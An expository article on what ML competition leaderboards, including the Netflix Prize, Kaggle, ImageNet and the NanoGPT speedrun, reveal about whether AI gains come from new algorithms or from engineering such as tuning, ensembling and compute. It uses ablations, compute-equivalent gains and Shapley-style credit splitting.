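# What competition leaderboards reveal about whether AI progress comes from algorithms or engineering

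## What counts as an algorithm and what counts as engineering

AI systems improve both because researchers invent new ways for a program to learn and because engineers, who are often the same people, clean up data, adjust settings, write faster code and add more computers. Both kinds of work raise scores, and a score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The distinction matters to forecasters because new ideas and bigger budgets may not keep coming at the same pace. It matters to governments because they can count chips more easily than ideas.

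Machine learning contests are a good place to look for evidence of whether AI progress comes from algorithms or engineering. An organiser publishes training data, sets one task and one scoring rule for everybody, and keeps the test answers secret. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces this format to work on speech recognition and machine translation, where Fred Jelinek of IBM began promoting it in the mid-1980s. Because the task stays fixed and every score has a date, anyone can see when performance jumped, and can often find out what changed by reading the winner's published code. This is much harder with ordinary research papers, since each team may choose its own data and baseline.

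### How a contest keeps score

A leaderboard is a contest's ranked list of entries. Kaggle, the most widely used contest platform, has two for each contest. It divides the test set into a public and a private part, shuffles the two together and releases all the examples without answers. Entrants submit predictions for every example but see only their score on the public part. Scores on the private part decide the final ranking after the deadline. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reanalysed a photo-quality contest in which 3,600 of the 12,000 test examples were used for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one.

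The split between public and private data exists because an entrant who submits repeatedly can tune a model to the quirks of the public examples. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a case from Kaggle's Higgs boson contest, in which the team at the top of the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score and fell to eighth place on the private data. Such a gain is neither an algorithm nor useful engineering. It also seems fairly rare. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores across 120 Kaggle classification contests and found little sign of it. Even among the best entries, the effect was typically under 1% in accuracy.

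A final score usually reflects a real improvement at the task, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement. After a contest, Kaggle encourages the top teams to publish a write-up, a forum post that explains what they built. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, collected 4,419 of these and had a language model list the techniques in each. The most frequent techniques included EfficientNet (an image-recognition network that Google introduced in 2019), LightGBM (a software library for models built from decision trees), data augmentation (making extra training examples by altering existing ones) and ensembles (combining the predictions of several models). A list like this is weak evidence about causes. Bönisch and Losaria caution that a technique's appearance in a write-up does not show that it helped, and some teams also describe what failed.

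An ablation can show how much one component contributes to a system's performance. Researchers remove the component, run the system again and measure how much performance drops. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits the computer scientist Allen Newell with bringing the term to technical systems. Modern ablations often swap the component for an older one instead. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They trained one version with a newer component and another with the older equivalent, tried several learning rates (the size of each training step) for each, and compared how much computation the two versions needed to reach the same error.

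Comparing a new component with an old one requires trying several learning rates, because a setting that suits the new component may cripple the old one, and researchers could then mistake a gain from tuning for a gain from the component. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that researchers too often propose many tweaks without proper ablations. They cite a series of improvements that had been attributed to clever network designs but turned out to come from better tuning. Since researchers can misjudge why their own systems improved, a winner's account of why an entry won also deserves some suspicion.

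### Three questions inside one

Even a perfect ablation leaves the terms "algorithm" and "engineering" ambiguous. Someone who asks which of them produced a gain may want to know which part of the system changed, whether the idea was new or borrowed, or whether the change reduced the arithmetic or only ran it faster. The same change can count as algorithmic by one of these criteria and as engineering by another.

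The architecture is the layout of the network, and the optimizer is the rule that updates its weights during training. Most people would call a change to either one algorithmic. Tuning means choosing settings without changing the method, systems work means making the same arithmetic run faster, and compute is the quantity of arithmetic. These three sound like engineering. Data is harder to classify. Economists of AI usually define "algorithmic progress" as the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed performance, and better data reduces that compute just as a better optimizer does. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "probably a bit of a misnomer" for this reason. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that their statistical model cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better use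 of the same data.

Ideas in any of these parts can be new or borrowed. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted 77 successive records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model to a set level of error in the least time, by where their ideas came from. An idea was "invented" if it originated in the race, "adapted" if entrants significantly modified existing work, and "imported" if they applied a known technique or library directly. One researcher did the sorting with the help of an AI coding tool, so the borderline cases depend on that person's judgement. The distinction is still needed, because a contest full of imported ideas shows how fast good ideas spread but gives little evidence of how fast people come up with them.

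Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, or individual arithmetic operations. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out the transformer's central calculation, saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOPs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) estimates that it makes certain training set-ups up to three times faster, a gain that a FLOP count does not show.

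Byrnes also shows how mixing the two measures leads to double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and usage drops to 40%. Clever programming then restores it to 60%. Recording this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would count the same improvement twice if the new chips had already been counted at 60%.

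The same technique can be an algorithm on some of these questions and engineering on others. Rotary position encoding, one way for a transformer to represent word order, is part of the architecture and reduces the arithmetic needed to reach a given error, so it counts as an algorithm on both of those questions. But speedrun entrants took it from earlier research and put it into a new codebase, so on the question of novelty their contribution was engineering. FlashAttention is nearly the opposite, because it was a new idea when it appeared but is systems work and removes no FLOPs.

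A narrow definition of novelty works best for sorting contest results. A novel method is an architecture, training objective, optimizer or inference procedure (a way of producing answers from a trained model) that did not exist before. Engineering is everything else that raises a score, including existing methods borrowed from elsewhere, data work, tuning, ensembling, faster code and more compute. Engineering in this sense includes much skilled and difficult work, and the label is not a judgment of its worth.

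### Measuring a gain in compute

Contests use different metrics, and there is no obvious way to compare a ten-point gain in accuracy on a mathematics test with a 10% drop in a language model's prediction error. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. If method A needs compute C to reach some level of performance and method B needs only C/f to reach the same level, the gain of B over A is f, so a method that halves the compute needed has a gain of 2.

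Their method starts with a fixed amount of compute but yields the same ratio. It compares two models trained with the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without. It then estimates C′, the compute the unimproved method would have needed to match the improved model's performance. The gain is C′/C.

Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.44-fold efficiency gain from replacing the original transformer's encoding with rotary encoding, so a run that needed 100 units of compute now needs about 69. Other groups' estimates range from 1.1 to 1.7, so the gain varies even when only one component is swapped.

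Often nobody has run the required experiment, so researchers can only give a lower bound on the gain. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken roughly 20 times as much training compute. On those benchmarks, tool use was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. There might be no gain on a test where the tools don't help.

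The measured gain will also be too large if the baseline used its own compute inefficiently. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute seven years later. That figure would have been 30, nearly a third lower, if AlexNet's makers had stopped training after 62 passes through the data.

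Compute-equivalent gain has two further limits. It can change with the amount of compute, which is why Gundlach and colleagues treat f as a function of C and warn against quoting a single number without its scale. It also measures only the size of an improvement, so whether the improvement was algorithmic or engineering has to be judged separately. For example, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks from further training on carefully cleaned data, which is engineering by the definition above.

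### Splitting the credit

Gains from independent changes multiply. If one change halves the compute and another cuts what remains to a third, together they reduce it by a factor of 6. Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 is also a product, because later models needed fewer passes through the data and many also needed fewer FLOPs per pass.

Because the gains multiply, shares of the credit have to be calculated with logarithms, which turn products into sums. If the total gain is F and one ingredient contributes a factor f, its share is log f / log F. In the speedrun, entrants made training about 31 times faster, and METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ones and 1.6 to invented ones. These are savings in time rather than FLOPs, but they multiply in the same way. Using logarithms, imported ideas supplied 55% of the progress, adapted ideas 32% and invented ideas 14%.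 Dividing 6.7 by 31 would wrongly put the imported share at about a fifth. Ho and colleagues use the same arithmetic to credit the transformer, which gave a gain of about 7 times, with some 20% of a total algorithmic gain of roughly 20,000 times.

All this assumes that an ingredient improves results by the same factor whatever else is in the system, which is often untrue. Imagine a contest in which a new method alone improves results by a factor of 2, tuning alone by a factor of 3, and the two together by a factor of 4 instead of 6, perhaps because both fix some of the same weaknesses. The credit each receives then depends on which was added first. If the method came first, it contributed a factor of 2, and tuning contributed another 2. If tuning came first, it contributed a factor of 3, and the method contributed only 4/3.

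| Order | Factor for the method | Factor for tuning | Method's share | Tuning's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method first | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50% | 50% |
| Tuning first | 1.33 | 3.00 | 21% | 79% |
| Average of both orders | 1.63 | 2.45 | 35% | 65% |

The last row uses the Shapley method, from cooperative game theory. It gives each ingredient its average contribution, measured here on the logarithmic scale, over every possible order of adding the ingredients. The shares always add up to the total, and no ingredient gets extra credit for being added early.

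A contest record shows ideas in only one order, the one in which entrants happened to have them. An ablation of the finished system treats each ingredient as if it had been added last. In the invented contest, removing the method would show a factor of 1.33 and removing tuning a factor of 2, for a product of 2.67, well short of the true 4. When ingredients depend on each other, ablations overstate the total instead. If neither ingredient does anything alone and the pair gives a factor of 4, removing either one loses the full factor of 4, so the two ablations imply a total of 16. Gundlach and colleagues found this kind of overstatement when they multiplied their single-component estimates for language models.

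A full Shapley calculation avoids both errors, but it needs a result for every combination of ingredients. Two ingredients require four results, and ten require 1,024. Ho and colleagues could apply it to a decade of language models because they computed the combinations from a fitted statistical model instead of training new language models, so the accuracy of their shares depends on that statistical model. Averaging over orders is also a convention for dividing credit, so the 35% doesn't measure how much smaller the gain in the imaginary contest would have been without the new method. Tuning alone gives 3, so the gain would have been a quarter smaller.

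## The Netflix Prize and Kaggle contests

In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. The company released about 100 million one-to-five-star ratings that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films, and withheld each customer's latest ratings to score the entries. The contest lasted nearly three years and the winners published long technical papers, so a reader can trace most of the improvement to particular changes.

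Netflix scored entries by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual stars. Cinematch had an error of 0.9514 on the half of the scoring data used for the public leaderboard. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) give the winning errors as 0.8712 in 2007, 0.8616 in 2008 and 0.8554 in 2009, improvements over Cinematch of 8.4%, 9.4% and 10.1%. About 84% of the total reduction therefore came in the first year. In *Big & Personal* (2013), an insider's account of Netflix's recommendations, Xavier Amatriain suggests that the rest took so long partly because people rate films inconsistently, which limits how accurate any system can be, and the contest's target was fairly close to that limit.

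### How matrix factorization works

Most of the successful models used matrix factorization. The method treats the ratings as a huge table with a row for each customer and a column for each film. About 99% of the table is empty, and the program predicts the missing entries by describing every customer and every film with a short list of numbers called factors. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, write the predicted rating as

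r̂ = μ + b_film + b_customer + q · p

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The two b terms are biases, which measure how far this film's ratings and this customer's ratings tend to lie above or below that average. The last term measures how well the film suits the customer, and is calculated by multiplying each of the film's factors (q) by the customer's matching factor (p) and adding the results.

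Koren and colleagues give the example of predicting how a customer called Joe would rate the film *Titanic*. The average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe rates films 0.3 lower than most customers, so the biases alone predict 3.9 stars. Now suppose the model also has two factors, with values of 1.0 and −0.5 for *Titanic* and −0.4 and 0.2 for Joe. Multiplying the two values for each factor gives −0.4 and −0.1, which lowers the prediction to 3.4 stars.

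The program learns the factors from the known ratings, without being given their meanings. It goes through the ratings one at a time, compares each with its prediction and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, with a penalty on large values to discourage memorising. On the Netflix data, the first factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other.

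Contestants adapted the idea of factorizing rating tables from research that predated the contest. Earlier researchers first filled in the missing entries with guesses, which required a lot of computation and could distort the data. In December 2006, a contestant writing as Simon Funk published a blog post that popularised training on the known ratings alone.

Contestants then had to work hard to run even this simple model well. Rendle and colleagues collected the scores that different teams reported for plain matrix factorization. Funk's error was about 0.93 on a practice set, or roughly 0.923 on the leaderboard data. Later teams reduced the same basic model's error to 0.8985. That gain of about 0.025 is more than twice the difference between the winning scores of 2007 and 2008, and it came from better settings and implementations of a known method.

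### What biases and dates added

The larger changes to the model came from discoveries about the data. According to *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009), the most important discovery of the first year was that people don't pick films to rate at random. The films a customer chose to rate therefore reveal something about their taste, whatever stars they gave. In the second year, teams concentrated on how ratings change over time. Films go in and out of fashion and customers become stricter or more generous, but the strongest effect lasted only a day. A customer's ratings from one day tend to cluster around a single value, perhaps because of their mood or because somebody else in the household is using the account.

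With 200 factors, matrix factorization with fixed biases had an error of 0.9009. SVD++, which added the list of films each customer had rated, lowered it to 0.8911, and timeSVD++, which also let biases and tastes change over time, lowered it to 0.8799. Using dates helped more here than making the model 20 times larger, since timeSVD++ with only 10 factors had an error of 0.8971, already lower than that of the first model with 200.

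It is debatable whether these two models count as novel methods. They do on the narrow definition, because their equations were new. But they extended a known model, and they worked because they used information that had been in the data all along. Many engineers would call that feature engineering, which means computing new inputs for a model from the raw data.

Another discovery, by the team Pragmatic Theory, shows how much the credit for a change can depend on what the system already contains. The team noticed that the number of films a customer rates on a given day helps to predict the ratings. In *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, Koren (2009) added this count to a model that contained only biases, and its error fell from 0.9555 to 0.9278. That was better than Cinematch, even though such a model can't match anyone's taste to a particular film. Koren hypothesized that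 people who rate many films in one sitting are working from memory, and that they remember some films mainly because they loved them and others mainly because they hated them.

Koren also added the count to a fuller model, a neighbourhood model that predicts a rating from the customer's ratings of similar films. The error fell only from 0.8885 to 0.8870, a drop of 0.0015, compared with 0.0277 in the simpler model. The fuller model already captured what sort of films a customer liked, so the count added little new information.

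### Blending hundreds of predictions

By February 2009, a single model could achieve most of the improvement the prize required. Pragmatic Theory's *8756* (2009), a short blog post, reported a model with an error of 0.8756, about 8% better than Cinematch. That model would have ranked only 47th on that day's leaderboard. The teams above it used ensembles, which contestants called blends.

Blending works because different models make partly different mistakes. If two models each have an error of 0.90 and the correlation between their mistakes is 0.93, averaging their predictions gives an error of 0.90 × √((1 + 0.93)/2), or about 0.884. Averaging would not reduce the error if the mistakes were identical.

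The winners used weighted combinations instead of plain averages. Choosing the weights by ordinary regression requires the true ratings, which Netflix kept secret, but Töscher and colleagues describe a workaround. For true ratings y and a model's predictions x, the sum of (y − x)² equals the sum of y² plus the sum of x² minus twice the sum of xy. Netflix reported the error of every submission, which gives the first sum. The team knew its own predictions and the overall spread of the true ratings, so it could solve for the sum of xy, the one missing quantity in the regression. The team also shrank the weights to limit overfitting to the leaderboard.

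| System | Error | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | – |
| Biases and daily rating counts only | 0.9278 | 2.5% |
| Koren's best single model | 0.8762 | 7.9% |
| Blend of 24 predictors | 0.8664 | 8.9% |
| Blend of 75 predictors | 0.8606 | 9.5% |
| Blend of 454 predictors | 0.8603 | 9.6% |
| Final winning entry | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

Koren produced the three blends in the middle of the table, combining each set of predictors with the same kind of algorithm. Going from 75 predictors to 454 reduced the error by only 0.0003, partly because a teammate had picked the 75 for how well they worked together. The 2007 entry shows the same pattern. Algorithms Analyzed's *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008) quotes the winners as saying that 3 of their 107 sets of predictions were enough for an error of 0.8793, and that in hindsight they would probably drop many of the others.

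The final entry gained its last half a percentage point mostly by combining predictions that were already blends of models. Töscher and colleagues found that 18 sets of predictions were enough to pass the 10% mark, but 11 of these were themselves blends of many models, so the system was much more complex than a blend of 18 models. By then, the team was training models one after another and choosing the settings for each that most improved the blend so far, even when this made the new model less accurate on its own.

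The order of the scores gives a rough division of credit for the total reduction in error, from 0.9514 to 0.8554. Matrix factorization with fixed biases accounts for just over half, the additions in SVD++ and timeSVD++ for 22%, further refinement of the single model for 4%, and blending for another 22%. Blending comes last in this order, which could distort its share, but its contribution barely changed as the underlying models improved. It reduced the error by 0.0202 in 2007, when the best single algorithm in the entry had an error of 0.8914 by Amatriain's figures, and by 0.0208 in 2009, although the blends had become far more elaborate.

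New algorithms supplied about a fifth of this gain if only SVD++ and timeSVD++ count as novel, and about half if Funk's training procedure counts too. The share is no higher because plain factorization's improvement from about 0.923 to 0.9009 came from tuning. The winners' accounts are compatible with either figure. Töscher and colleagues name two main sources of progress, better individual algorithms and better ensembles. Koren thinks that careful treatment of the simple bias terms mattered at least as much as breakthroughs in modelling.

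### What Netflix used

Netflix put only a small part of this work into its product. Amatriain reports that engineers there examined the 107 models behind the 2007 entry and took the two best. These were a matrix factorization model with an error of 0.8914 and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, with an error of 0.8990. A simple weighted blend of the two lowered the error to 0.88, achieving almost 90% of the improvement from all 107 combined. The engineers still had to make the models handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, as well as the new ratings that members kept adding. Both models were in use in 2013.

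Netflix also tested some of the new methods from the final 2009 ensemble, but decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering effort of putting them into production. By then it was also moving to streaming, which let it see what people played and searched for, so predicting star ratings accurately became less important for good recommendations. Netflix later dropped the five-star scale, as it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*. Its decision not to deploy the new methods is therefore good evidence that the last percentage point of accuracy wasn't worth the engineering effort to Netflix, but weaker evidence about the quality of the methods.

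### Old methods, properly tuned

After the contest, researchers kept publishing new ways to predict ratings, and many tested them on MovieLens 10M, a public set of 10 million film ratings. Their papers reported steady progress over older methods. Rendle and colleagues reran the older methods more carefully, and most of that progress disappeared.

| Method | Error in earlier papers | Error when rerun |
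|---|---|---|
| Plain matrix factorization | 0.8256 and 0.8030 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| AutoRec, a neural network | 0.7820 | – |
| LLORMA | 0.7815 | – |
| MRMA, the best of the newer methods | 0.7634 | – |
| Bayesian factorization with dates and viewing lists | – | 0.7485 |

Bayesian matrix factorization uses the same model as plain matrix factorization but averages over many plausible sets of factors instead of using just one. Earlier papers had ranked it among the weakest methods, but when properly set up, it matched MRMA, the record holder from 2017, and beat all the other new methods. Plain factorization, trained as Funk had trained it, beat AutoRec and LLORMA. Rendle and colleagues then applied two lessons from the Netflix Prize, adding dates and lists of which films each person had rated, and beat MRMA by 0.0149. The newer methods had taken about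 four years to improve by a similar amount, from LLORMA's 0.7815 to MRMA's 0.7634.

Larger models explain little of this. Plain factorization with 64 factors had an error of 0.7756 when rerun, against 0.7720 with 512. The usual statistical checks would not have caught the problem either. A standard deviation shows how much results vary when researchers repeat the same set-up, so it can be tiny even if the set-up is bad. Earlier papers gave standard deviations as low as 0.0004 for Bayesian factorization, while the poor set-up had raised its error by 0.056.

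Rendle and colleagues did not retune the newer methods, and they accept that those might also improve with retuning, so the reruns don't prove that the old methods are better. Koren had been on the winning Netflix team and might be expected to favour its techniques, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the runs. The reruns do establish that a five-year sequence of published improvements, which looked like algorithmic progress, largely reflected how badly people had run the baselines.

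The Netflix Prize avoided this because it paid for low error regardless of method, so contestants had a reason to keep improving old methods. Academic researchers have little reason to do so, since reviewers rarely want a paper that reports a better score for a familiar technique. A contest can therefore compare old and new methods more fairly than the research literature does, even when nobody in the contest invents anything.

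### The same recipe on Kaggle

Koren's write-up is also a good introduction to how people win Kaggle contests on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns such as sales or medical records. With 30 days left, the team judged that another model was unlikely to help and turned to blending its models better. Koren used stacking, in which a second-level model takes the first-level models' predictions as inputs and learns to combine them. The second-level model needs data that the first-level models haven't trained on, or it will give too much weight to whichever of them memorised the most.

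Koren's second-level model used gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts one number for each group. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each trained to predict the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose a customer gave a film 5 stars and the current prediction is 4, an error of 1. If the next tree predicts 0.5 for this customer's group, the program multiplies that by a fraction, 0.18 in Koren's set-up, and adds the result to the prediction, which becomes 4.09. The program then trains the following tree on the remaining error of 0.91. Koren used 200 such trees for the largest sets of predictors.

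Koren engineered features at this level too. He gave the boosted trees the number of films each customer had rated, the number of ratings each film had received, the date and the daily rating count, so that the blend could rely on different models in different situations. Adding the factors from a timeSVD++ model and data on similar films reduced the error of the 24-predictor blend from 0.8664 to 0.8660. The trees were convenient but less accurate than the neural networks a teammate used for blending, and Koren admits he had hoped for more.

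On Kaggle, gradient boosting soon became the main method for tabular data. In *XGBoost: A Scalable Tree Boosting System*, Chen and Guestrin (2016) reported that of 29 winning solutions published on Kaggle's blog in 2015, 17 used XGBoost, their own software library for gradient boosting, and 11 used deep neural networks. The statistician Jerome Friedman had published gradient boosting in 2001, well before Kaggle or XGBoost existed. XGBoost added some algorithmic refinements, including a better way to handle missing values, but much of its appeal was that it ran over ten times faster than popular alternatives on a single machine.

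Borrowing is just as common in contests on text. Nearly all recent winners who built on language models used Qwen, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the 2025 survey of winning solutions by ML Contests, a website that tracks competitions. Most winners' training budgets in the survey were below $100, though the highest rose from about $500 in 2024 to more than $60,000 in 2025, when the winners of a mathematics contest trained on 512 GPUs. These budgets leave out what Alibaba spent on training Qwen, so a contestant who adapts such a model for $50 is drawing on a large amount of compute that doesn't appear in the contest's record.

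### Do winners only tune?

In many Kaggle contests, the winners' own contribution is largely to tune and combine existing methods. But some of the improvement comes from new methods developed outside the contests, which contestants are quick to test.

TabPFN and TabM are two recent examples. TabPFN is a transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it reads the rows with known answers and predicts the missing ones without further training. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) presents it as a method for tables of up to 10,000 rows. On classification tasks, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform an ensemble of the strongest older methods that had been tuned for four hours, so here a new method took the place of extensive tuning.

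TabM is harder to classify because ensembling, which is engineering when a contestant does it by hand at the end, is part of the model's architecture. *TabM: Advancing Tabular Deep Learning with Parameter-Efficient Ensembling* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2024) describes a single neural network that makes several predictions for each case and averages them. The predictions come from versions of the network that share most of their weights, so the model gets much of the benefit of an ensemble with a fraction of the computation.

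Leaderboards can't separate the value of such methods from the skill of the people who choose them, so a controlled comparison is more informative. *TabArena: A Living Benchmark for Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Erickson et al., 2025) compares types of models on 51 selected datasets, testing each type with its default settings, after tuning, and as an ensemble of several tuned versions. This comes close to what Rendle and colleagues had asked for, a standard benchmark on which people keep improving the baselines.

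In the 2025 results, gradient-boosted trees remained strong, but neural networks caught up when they were given more computing time and ensembled. Whether trees or networks did better therefore depended partly on how much engineering each received. Pretrained models such as TabPFN did best on the smaller datasets, which suggests that a new method can produce a real gain even against well-tuned competitors. Ensembles of different types of model did better still, much as they had for Netflix. However, some neural networks received too much weight in these ensembles because they had overfitted the data used to choose the weights.

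## ImageNet, new architectures and the retraining of old ones

The ImageNet challenge is often cited as the contest in which a new algorithm transformed a field. Each year from 2010 to 2017, teams trained programs on about 1.2 million labelled images to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. A program could name five categories for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The organisers published the winning errors in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and, for the later years, in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017).

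| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Known for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features with an older type of classifier |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | More detailed hand-designed features, compressed to save memory |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | A large convolutional network trained on GPUs |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Several convolutional networks, improved by visualising what they had learned |
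| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | A deeper and wider network that economised on arithmetic |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% | Residual connections and up to 152 layers |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | A weighted combination of existing networks |
| 2017 | WMW (SENet) | 2.25% | Squeeze-and-excitation, which adjusts the weight of each filter's output |

The organisers changed some categories between 2010 and 2012, so the earliest scores are only roughly comparable. Error fell by the most percentage points in 2012, but by the largest proportion in 2015, when it nearly halved. Every winner from 2012 onwards averaged the predictions of several networks, so none of these falls measures the effect of a new architecture alone.

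### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. So the older methods had stalled, and AlexNet beat the runner-up by 9.8 percentage points with the same training images. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), AlexNet was the only deep learning entry that year, and there had been none in 2010 or 2011. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning.

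A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so it can pick out an edge or a patch of fur wherever it appears. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones and respond to larger, more complex shapes. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), the team's contest slides, describes a network with seven hidden layers and 60 million weights that took about a week to train on two GPUs.

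The AlexNet paper reports several ablations. Removing any one of the middle layers raised top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong, by about 2 percentage points. The activation function, which transforms each artificial neuron's output, mainly affected training speed. Many earlier networks used tanh, which flattens out for large inputs and slows learning. AlexNet used max(0, x), which reached the same training error six times faster in a test on a smaller network.

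The team augmented the training data with random crops of the images and their mirror images. Without these, the network overfitted so badly that they would have had to make it much smaller. Varying the colours as well lowered top-1 error by more than 1 point. Using two GPUs gave them enough memory for twice as many filters in most layers. This lowered top-1 error by 1.7 points and top-5 error by 1.2 compared with the narrower network that fitted on one GPU. This comparison measures the effect of model size, since a second GPU doesn't improve predictions by itself.

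Each of these effects is much smaller than the 9.8-point lead. Ensembling also had a small effect, as averaging five AlexNets reduced the top-5 error from 18.2% to 16.4%. Most of the lead came from what all the ablated versions shared, a large convolutional network trained on a large dataset.

Researchers had been training convolutional networks since the 1980s, although Hinton and two other pioneers, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, later wrote that mainstream computer vision had "largely forsaken" them until 2012. The activation function came from work Hinton had co-written two years earlier. The best candidate for a novel method is dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in certain layers during training so that they can't rely too heavily on one another. The paper reports substantial overfitting without dropout but gives no score for that version.

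AlexNet was mostly engineering by the narrow definition of novelty, because it made an old architecture work with far more computation and data. It is still strong evidence that the choice of algorithm matters, since rivals using the same images and older methods made no progress that year.

### Residual connections

ResNet, the 2015 winner, is a clearer case of a new method. Researchers had been improving their networks by adding layers, but beyond a certain depth the results got worse, even on the training images, so overfitting wasn't the cause. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, point out that a deeper network should always be able to match a shallower one, because the extra layers could simply pass their input along unchanged. In practice, training failed to find that solution. Their remedy was to add the input of each small block of layers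 to its output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the block's input and F(x) is what its layers compute. If the block should leave x unchanged, it only has to learn F(x) = 0, which should be easier than learning to copy x through several layers.

| Network | Top-1 error, 18 layers | Top-1 error, 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without residual connections | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With residual connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

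Residual connections add no weights and almost no arithmetic, so comparing networks with and without them isolates their effect unusually well. They lowered the error by 3.5 percentage points at 34 layers and by almost nothing at 18, so someone who had tested them only on the smaller network might have discarded them.

Connections that skip layers had a long history before ResNet, and at about the same time another group was developing "highway networks", which control similar connections with learned gates. ResNet also relied on existing techniques such as batch normalization, which keeps the values inside a network in a stable range. The winning 3.57% error rate came from an ensemble.

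Combining existing networks could reduce errors as much as inventing a new one. According to ImageNet's official results for 2016, the winners combined several existing architectures, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. Their error rate was 2.99%, compared with 3.03% for the team that invented ResNeXt, a new variant of ResNet, and also entered an ensemble. The difference was about 40 images out of 100,000. A Samsung team had an error rate of 3.61% with one network and 3.17% with three. That was an improvement of 0.44 points, in a year when the winning error rate fell by only 0.58.

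The 2017 contest was the last, as ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017) announced. The winners that year added squeeze-and-excitation to ResNeXt. Squeeze-and-excitation averages each filter's output over the whole image and uses the averages to set each filter's weight.

### Retraining a 2015 network

Researchers kept using ImageNet after the contest ended, but they usually reported the top-1 accuracy of a single network on 50,000 public validation images. New architectures kept raising this figure, including vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Papers often compared the score of a new architecture, trained with the latest techniques, with ResNet's old published score, so the difference reflected both the architecture and the training. Comparisons of film-rating models had a similar problem.

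Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, isolated the effect of training by retraining ResNet-50, the 50-layer ResNet, without changing its architecture. Its accuracy had been 75.3% with the original recipe and 76.1% in a widely used later implementation. Their best recipe raised it to 80.4%. They trained for 600 passes through the data instead of 90, used a newer optimizer and larger batches, and augmented the data more heavily, for instance by blending two photographs into one.

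Longer training explains only part of the gain. Their least compute-intensive recipe made 100 passes but used smaller images, so it needed roughly 40% less arithmetic than the original, and it still reached 78.1%. Tuning could also matter more than new ideas. In the 300-pass recipe, raising the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.005 added 1.6 points, while a modified training objective added about half a point over the best version with the usual one.

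The best ResNet-50 recipe helped older architectures much more than newer ones:

| Architecture | Earlier accuracy | With the ResNet-50 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| SENet-154 | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.9% | 81.6% |

SENet-154, which uses the 2017 winners' squeeze-and-excitation, was 3 points ahead of ResNet-152 in the earlier results but slightly behind it with the new training recipe. This doesn't prove that its design was useless, because Wightman and colleagues tuned the recipe for ResNet-50 and didn't adapt it to the other architectures.

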